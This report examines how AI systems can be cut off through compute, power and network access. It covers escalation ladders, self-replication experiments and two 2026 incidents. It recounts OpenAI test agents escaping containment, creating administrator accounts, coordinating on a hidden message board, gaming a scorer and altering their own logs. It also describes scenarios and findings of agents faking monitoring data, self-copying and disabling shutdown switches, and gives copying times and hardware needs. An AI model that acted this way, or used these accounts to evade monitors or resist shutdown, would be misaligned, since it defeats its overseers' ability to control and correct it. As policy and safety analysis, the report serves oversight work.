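# Shutting off an AI system's compute, power and network access: law, institutions and feasibility

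## What would be cut off, and who controls it?

An AI system runs on specialised chips, which the industry calls "compute". The chips sit in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and network connections link them to users and to whatever the system acts on. A cutoff removes some or all of the system's compute, power and network access, temporarily or permanently. "Kill switch" is the popular name for any mechanism that stops an AI system quickly.

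Two events in the summer of 2026 made this a practical question. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, agents that its rival OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) starts from both events and argues that the image of an off switch is misleading, because an AI system that acts in the world is made of parts owned by several firms, and each firm can stop only its own parts.

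### From a request to a model and back

Suppose a wholesaler handles its bills with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools and accounts. An employee types an instruction to pay whatever is due this week and email each supplier. The instruction goes first to the agent's program, ordinary software on a server the wholesaler rents. The program adds a list of the available tools (the bank account, the mailbox, the accounting database) and sends both over the internet to the company that provides the model. That company's servers run the model on AI chips and return an answer.

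The model's answer is only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". When the task calls for a payment, the model outputs a structured request naming the tool and details such as the payee and amount. The program then makes the payment with the wholesaler's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open its accounts, and sends the model the whole conversation so far plus the bank's reply. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or stops for some other reason. But Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and one customer request can set off several searches before the customer sees anything.

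As Perez points out, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it, and that program is conventional software. Someone can revoke the program's credential, close its account or sever its connection, whatever the model produces. But the program also keeps the record of the task, so if one model provider stops responding, the program could in principle send the same conversation to another provider's model and continue.

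### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. In the table, "deployer" means the organisation that puts the agent into use, here the wholesaler.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | No new output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
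| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses a tool or an account | The program, which may retry, substitute another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program can also start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no requests | The program, with its tool calls already issued |
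| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | No access to processors | Chips already in place, since export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | The equipment on that supply goes dark | Anything running elsewhere, and every effect outside the building |

Stopping a model and stopping its servers differ mostly in how many users they affect. A provider can use software to end one customer's output while the servers keep running for others, but shutting down the servers takes the model away from everyone they were serving.

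The column on control is simplified. Where Anthropic runs the web search, Anthropic can shut it off and the deployer cannot. The service at the other end can also cut off access. For example, the wholesaler's bank can refuse its key. Hugging Face, the target of the July intrusion, stopped it without knowing whose agents were involved. A chip maker has little control over a chip after the sale unless it builds in something like a licence that the chip must keep renewing, which is still a proposal. Whoever runs the data center can disconnect the chip today. Cutting off utility power does less than it appears to where a data center has its own batteries and generators.

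The list is also incomplete, as Perez acknowledges. It omits a site exposed by the July incident, in which roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components. The agents were supposed to read the store but not alter it, and closing that channel would have been one way to break up the group. The list also doesn't treat the network between machines as a separate site, although it is an obvious place to intervene.

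### What a halt does not undo

Suppose the wholesaler discovers on Wednesday that its agent has been paying a fraudster's invoices. The model provider can block the agent, the wholesaler can shut down the program, and the data center can cut the power. But the money is already in an account at another bank, the confirmation emails are in other people's inboxes, and the wholesaler's own accounting database still has the false entries. Stopping the agent changes none of this, because none of it depends on the agent continuing to run. Perez calls this the blind spot of stop: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain."

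People tend to forget pending actions. A payment the agent scheduled for Friday will go out even if the agent is shut off before then, because the bank's computer holds the instruction. A clean stop means finding every scheduled task and every instruction already sent, and cancelling each one with whoever holds it. Reversing completed actions is harder. In one of Perez's failure scenarios, unwinding a finished trade is slow, costly and incomplete. In another, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. After the agent is halted, the plants take days to recover, and the population has no other water in the meantime.

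An abrupt power cut may destroy or corrupt the logs of what the agent did, which people need to repair the damage. This is a reason to prefer a switch closer to the agent's accounts when there is time to find one.

### Weights, training and serving

The model's servers run a file containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Turning off a server doesn't delete the file, so the operator can load it again once the power returns, and any copies running on other machines keep running in the meantime.

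Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights. Serving, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights to answer requests. Halting training keeps a new model from being finished but leaves existing models in service. If only serving is halted, existing models stop answering requests but training can continue.

The two share machines, though. Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The company treats its compute as one pool for all of these, so an official could not stop only the public product by shutting down a particular building. Closing public access would leave most of the activity running, including internal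 tests of the kind in which OpenAI's agents escaped, where the agents had no customer accounts to suspend.

Everything so far assumes that the developer keeps the weights to itself and sells access, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. The developer of a closed-weight model like these can withdraw it. If a developer instead publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, nobody can recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, and users can get round the model's built-in safeguards with further training or cleverly worded prompts. In terms of the six sites, control over the model and its servers passes from the developer to everyone who runs a copy. Whoever carries out a cutoff then has to find those people or the machines they use.

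### Whose machines they are

A few companies own most of the hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI presumes that Google's AI laboratory runs mostly on chips Google owns. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

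The rental arrangement determines who can shut off what. A cloud provider owns and manages the machines, so it can stop a customer's server with a software command. A colocation provider supplies space, power and cooling for machines the customer brings. It can cut the electricity or unplug a cable, but it normally can't log in and stop one program while leaving others running.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing describes one developer's computing supply in unusual detail. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company uses the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. To save money and depend less on any one supplier, Anthropic built software that spreads work across these suppliers and across four makes of chip. This software would also make a cutoff at any one supplier less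 effective, since the work could move to the others as far as their spare capacity allowed. Around the end of September 2026, the company also began signing leases for sites where partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, which adds to the number of firms that could cut off some of its computing.

Customers also get access to AI models through several companies. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Microsoft also hosts some of OpenAI's models itself, according to Epoch AI. So the "model provider" in the table may be a different company from the one that trained the model, and an order addressed only to the developer could miss some of the servers.

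### Narrow and broad cutoffs

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible interventions into levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, who may not be the AI system's developer or owner. Networks, which are missing from the list of six sites, have their own level.

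Their most useful point is that every level offers both narrow and broad options. On the network, an operator can temporarily block a single internet address or break the connections between a great many. In a data center, it can disconnect one chip or the entire site. A software measure can therefore be more drastic than a physical one. Withdrawing a popular model through software affects all its users, while pulling one server from a rack may inconvenience nobody else.

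Broad cutoffs do more collateral damage. Much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top frontier laboratories, as Epoch AI points out, so shutting down a large cloud site could halt a lot of unrelated work. Responders would ordinarily start with a narrow cutoff and widen it only if that failed. But a narrow cutoff requires more knowledge. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the person giving the order would have to find out: where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. In July, OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which company to call.

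### Three purposes of a cutoff

People who call for an AI "off switch" want to switch off different things. Some want the means to halt development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, uses the phrase in its *Summary* (2026) for humanity's ability to monitor and restrict AI development as a whole. Controls that would serve this aim overlap with the ones above. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, includes kill switches on chips and limits on the links between them. But halting development is a different problem, because it is a lasting policy directed at systems that mostly do not exist yet. Perez observes that proposals to slow development leave open how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

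Misuse and loss of control are the main concerns, because in both cases a system is already running and someone has to intervene. In misuse, a person directs the system toward harm, for example by using a commercial model to break into computers. The developer and the cloud company then also want the misuse stopped, and narrow measures may be enough. Feldgoise and colleagues mention blocking the attacker's internet address, restricting access to the model, blocking the program that drives it and disconnecting chips. The attacker can still return with a new account or run an open-weight model on private machines.

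Loss of control means that human oversight has failed to constrain the system itself. If an agent has left its contained environment without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader switches at once and, Feldgoise and colleagues add, more coordination among the switches' owners. The agent may also resist being stopped. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are already building emergency brakes for such a case, but that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

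## In which emergencies could a cutoff stop an AI system?

Someone can stop an AI system by unplugging it if it runs on one known server. Unplugging becomes less reliable once the system runs in many places, or once people depend on it too much to want it off. People often suggest it when they hear that an AI system might become dangerous. President Trump has made a similar point, saying that people will "always have something to stop them", according to Axios.

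### "Can't we just unplug it?"

Officials at the UK Foreign Office put this question to the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut, who answered it in *Can't we just unplug it?* The essay lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug, any one of which may make shutdown impossible if it is strong enough. A system can gain power faster than people can react, or without their noticing. People may also see its power but miss its harmful aims. It can have defences, such as weapons, hacking skill, propaganda and legal protection. It can copy itself or otherwise expand. It can also be robust, partly because good engineers try to remove every single point of failure so that a service keeps running even if someone unplugs some of its machines.

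The remaining property is dependence. The switch still works, but anyone whose job, income or comfort rests on the system has an incentive to oppose a cutoff, so people may not agree to use it. Sourbut expected this pressure to arrive before the others, and thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic need.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to AI companies, which would lose revenue by shutting off their own systems. It points out that companies have seen models plan to steal their own weights and have explained the incidents away, for example by saying the test was contrived. Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers in June 2026, but it was complying with a government directive, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do on its own judgement.

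The page also argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could run somewhere else. Nobody can test this on today's systems. If the argument is right, a cutoff would come too late in the worst cases. Weaker models have already shown some of this behaviour. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' bill* reported in July 2026 that models had been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

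### Six responses, from monitoring to the grid

Cutting the power is one of several ways to respond. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists the options in the order responders would try them, moving to the next when one failed.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
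| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, keys or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
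| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute outside the United States |

Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive option. The measures that come first already show some weakness. Colgan and colleagues see signs in testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

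They give four reasons why the first five rungs might all fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to, because the system is operating autonomously. The system may be compromised, with its credentials and monitoring used against the people in charge. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

A capable system could cause these failures, so treating them as independent would understate the chance of all four happening together. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were unrelated, all four would coincide once in 10,000 emergencies. But a system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard all four failures at once as the situation a hostile system would try to arrange.

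### The middle-range case

In the white paper's main scenario, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further as an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, and it begins extracting payments. The firm's monitoring detects none of this because the agent is supplying false logs.

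By this point the first three measures have failed, but someone can still cut the electricity to the machines because they are in a building with a known address.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut matters most in emergencies of intermediate severity. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles. In a mild incident, the developer or deployer can usually stop the system with software. In between, the harm is serious but ordinary law still applies, so much depends on who has authority to cut the power and how long they take.

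Even here, the grid is seldom the best place to intervene, because the colocation operator can disconnect the firm's machines without involving the utility. A grid cut is useful only if the operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could currently cut the power both quickly and lawfully.

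*Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, a post on an online forum, weighs two views on how likely a rogue system is to be dangerous but still beatable. The first is that if AI abilities jump very suddenly, nobody could mount serious opposition to the first rogue system able to threaten humanity, so it would probably also be the last. The post calls this view theoretically compelling. The second is that abilities have so far developed unevenly, and current systems need a great deal of compute and data. If that continues, a rogue system could do a lot of damage and still have weaknesses that people can exploit.

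### The race between copying and shutdown

For a cutoff to stop a system, and not just one copy of it, responders must be able to locate the hardware. There must also be few enough copies to shut down together. And they must finish before the system can establish itself out of reach:

detection time + decision time + execution time < copying time

Copying time here means the time the system needs to get a working copy running somewhere the cutoff doesn't cover. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

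Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*). At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model this size fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection running at 10 gigabits a second could transfer them in about 13 minutes, and one running at 1 gigabit a second in about 2.2 hours. If the recipient of a shutdown order contested it for three days, even the slower connection could carry 32 complete copies in that time.

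These are best-case transfer times, and a copy also needs hardware to run on. Running 1 terabyte of weights at normal speed requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Finding and keeping machines like that may well take longer than moving the file.

Detection may take longest of all. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured copying directly with smaller models. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares this with the median of 10 days that an organisation takes to detect an intrusion, a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant. That figure covers intrusions in general. An AI copying itself should be easier to notice because it moves large files and puts a heavy load on the chips, though both are routine in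 a data center that runs AI.

Responders also have a better chance of stopping an AI system if they can slow its copying. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, which a rogue system might otherwise use to get money and machines. According to the paper, shutdown is technically fairly simple while the system is confined to a few data centers that people can find, but may not be feasible once it has spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked devices. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the extreme measures that would then remain, such as shutting down the global internet.

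### Smaller sites and open weights

An AI system can run on far fewer chips than its training required, which makes the hardware running it harder to find. Training processes an enormous body of data and occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Once the weights are finished, a single copy needs only enough chips to hold them and compute each answer. A company with millions of customers needs huge data centers because it runs many copies at once, but a rogue system could get by with one copy. As Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

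In experiments by Air and colleagues, the largest model that copied itself had 122 billion parameters and ran on two high-end chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A 27-billion-parameter model needed only one, at $1 to $2 an hour, and is small enough for a top consumer graphics card. Neither model would use enough electricity for anyone monitoring consumption to notice.

An open-weight model stops meeting the condition that few copies exist on the day it is released. People can still shut down a particular agent built on the model if they know where it runs, but anyone who has the weights can start another. An agent may not need to copy its weights to a new machine. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face at the destination.

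The benefit of cutting off a closed model depends a good deal on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap at about four to eight months in December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. On Palisade's copying task, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by early May 2026, about two months after GPT-5.4 came out, although both were well behind Anthropic's best model. If the general gap is still about four to eight months, taking a dangerous closed model offline would keep similar abilities out of public hands only for months.

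### Can models copy themselves yet?

In controlled tests by Air and colleagues, AI models instructed to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there sometimes succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. The rate rose to 16% with Opus 4.5 that November and 81% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. These closed models installed a copy of an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. The open-weight models copied themselves, at rates up to 33%.

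All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This affects some models more than others, and GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a first machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. But the 122-billion-parameter model's success rate fell at each step of the chain, from 19% of attempts at the first to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those rates held independently and each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three steps, though a real copy could keep trying.

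The targets were much easier to break into than most computers on the internet. Each had a deliberate weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agents where to find them. Few servers on the public internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. Criminals pose a somewhat different problem for a cutoff, because they can restart what responders shut down.

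Other work points toward AI systems with no provider that could shut them off. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and released it on a test network. It kept itself going by running open-weight models on the computers it took over. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published in October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman looked at much weaker hardware, such as cheap television boxes and smart ovens. They found that small models could complete many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. At the historical rate of improvement, small models would match them by the end of 2026.

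A system spread across household devices would have no central point to shut off. But it might spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double, which would give defenders more time than Palisade's hourly copies. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the experiments did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

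AI systems have had more trouble staying on other people's machines than getting onto them. The UK AI Security Institute measures the necessary skills separately, using tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced in *RepliBench*. In results from the third quarter of 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the top five models were best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto that compute and keep their access to it. Those results are more than a year old, and the Palisade figures suggest that at least the copying has become much easier since.

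Air and colleagues report that the institute had also seen no model spontaneously try to replicate in its evaluations. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), written after the Hugging Face incident, says that AI systems had already broken into other systems and out of containment, but still describes full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

Paying for servers and passing identity checks also remain obstacles for AI agents, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch reporting. So far, engineers have contained incidents by switching the models off. Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models. An AI company's own data center is such an environment, because the chips and software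 are already in place and the agent has no rent to pay.

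## What happened when AI systems were actually stopped?

Two events in the summer of 2026 give the most detailed evidence on how a real stop works, and a catalogue of earlier AI failures gives the broadest evidence. In June, a developer immediately carried out a stop that a government had ordered. In July, the victim of an intrusion stopped it without anyone ordering a stop.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

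On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on public sale behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and pass risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited national security without giving details.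 By October the government had published neither the directive nor its legal basis, Perez notes.

Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but left its other models running. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to switch the two models off.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do the same, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted this done through a statutory process based on technical facts.

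Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later supported the objection with tests. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. If the results are right, the cutoff did very little to hinder attackers, who could have got the same help from models the order did not cover.

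Switching the models back on took much longer than switching them off. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, about 19 days after the letter. Anthropic restored access on its own platforms first and promised access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible. The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did, so some disruption to users continued after the order ended. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI barely cover this stage, when someone has to decide whether a repair is good enough and who gets access first.

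Users abroad lost Fable 5 for the same 19 days as US users. But some US organisations had Mythos 5 back on June 26, while four days later Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its remaining partners, including those in other countries. These partners use the model to defend their systems, so the delay harmed security as well as business.

Anthropic thanked users for bearing with the disruption but did not quantify it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), written on the fifteenth day, called the blackout "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. The financial damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms could have built much on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. The same order against a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would have cost far more and met more opposition.

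The episode tested only the easy part of an emergency shutdown. One letter led Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model from all its users the same day. But the company complied despite disagreeing, and the model was not acting on its own or trying to stay in service. The case also doesn't show that officials can recognise an emergency, because the danger they acted on may have been slight.

### The Hugging Face incident

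Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion with its own monitoring software, which uses a language model to pick out real threats from many security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that spread through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. The company closed the hole the attackers had used, removed them, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing which model was driving the attack.

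Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender examining attack code from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A responder without such a model ready would have been slower.

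Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion into its own systems, but the agents were on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI's tests continued for another week. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure on July 19. The same day, in a separate test, a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending one group of agents would not have been enough without also removing what they left behind.

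Attribution was slow and depended partly on luck. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On July 19 an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on July 21.

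Perez's figure of four days for attribution fits if the count starts at the disclosure. Attribution came a week after the intrusion ended on July 13, and 12 days after the agents first reached the public internet on July 8. OpenAI's alert came on the eleventh of those 12 days, close to the ten-day median for detecting intrusions in general.

After OpenAI learned of the problem, it took more than a week to find everything it needed to shut down, even though it controlled all the systems involved. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the company stopped the running tests and blocked the evaluation on July 20. In the first hours of that day, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that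 family of research models. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and serving of the research model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. An outside official who had a list of buildings but no inventory of model versions would probably have missed more.

OpenAI had also passed up earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring alert led responders to the same message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the shared software store that carried the messages crashed. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, made some repairs and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were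 on the internet the next day. OpenAI admits in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the messages meant.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a cybersecurity test, and that its own security team had discovered the activity. Two reports published on August 26 corrected this first public account by showing that the discovery came late. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

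METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had asked to examine the agents' behaviour, also revised the account of the attack's scale and motive. They found that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack. The agents did not need the solutions, because they had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. They also spent some of their effort altering the records of their own actions. This account does not fully agree with OpenAI's report of the same day, which still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Responders in an emergency have to guess what a system is trying to do before they choose how much to shut down, and in this case the first public guess was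 not revised for five weeks.

The incident is the closest recorded case to a loss-of-control emergency, but the agents were pursuing a test score. A system trying to avoid shutdown would have used the 12 days differently. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and it later found that the review system in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The case is therefore better evidence about internal testing than about models sold to the public.

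### What the record of earlier incidents adds

Two cases cannot show what usually happens when an AI system causes harm, so Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. In May 2026, before either of the summer's events, it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Each model read the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it. Screening removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

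In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the system, so withdrawing a product after the harm is complete does not qualify. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is still counted as having no stop.

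Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Private organisations decided on 76, including Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016. Agencies and other executive authorities ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting systems off. The remaining 32 were technical cutoffs that worked inside the system in real time, which is the strict meaning of "kill switch".

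Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped each system. A stop was possible in principle in all 1,213 cases. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a usable way to stop the system and did not use it. In another 506, the means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make someone else do so. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that American courts used for years to predict reoffending. Its inaccuracy and racial skew were well documented, but no institution had the job of suspending it. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to build new technology to make a stop possible. One of these is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

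The balance changes sharply with the kind of system and the kind of harm.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
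| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |

For agentic systems, then, technology was missing six times as often as legal authority. But Perez's agentic category includes self-driving cars. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The Tesla and the mall robot lacked a way to recognise a hazard in time, which is a different problem from shutting down an agent in a data center. Six cases are too few to establish what the operators of such an agent would lack. Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance and presents it as exploratory.

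The quality of the classifications varies. Claude and Codex agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, although it tends to run low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and overruled them in five.

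The finding that most systems were never stopped is well supported. In 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, the system was never stopped. The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain, because Perez has no measure of how often the models agreed on it.

One convention also accounts for much of the legal total. Perez's rules automatically class harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasons that the main things missing are a duty to take the material down and a remedy that works across borders. He also acknowledges that reliable screening is not technically feasible, and that a reader who gave this more weight would call many of the cases technical. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and reclassifying just those as technical would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%. Perez ran a narrower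 check, reversing the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the legal share stayed at 68% or more. The convention barely affects the result for agentic systems, which includes only five legal cases.

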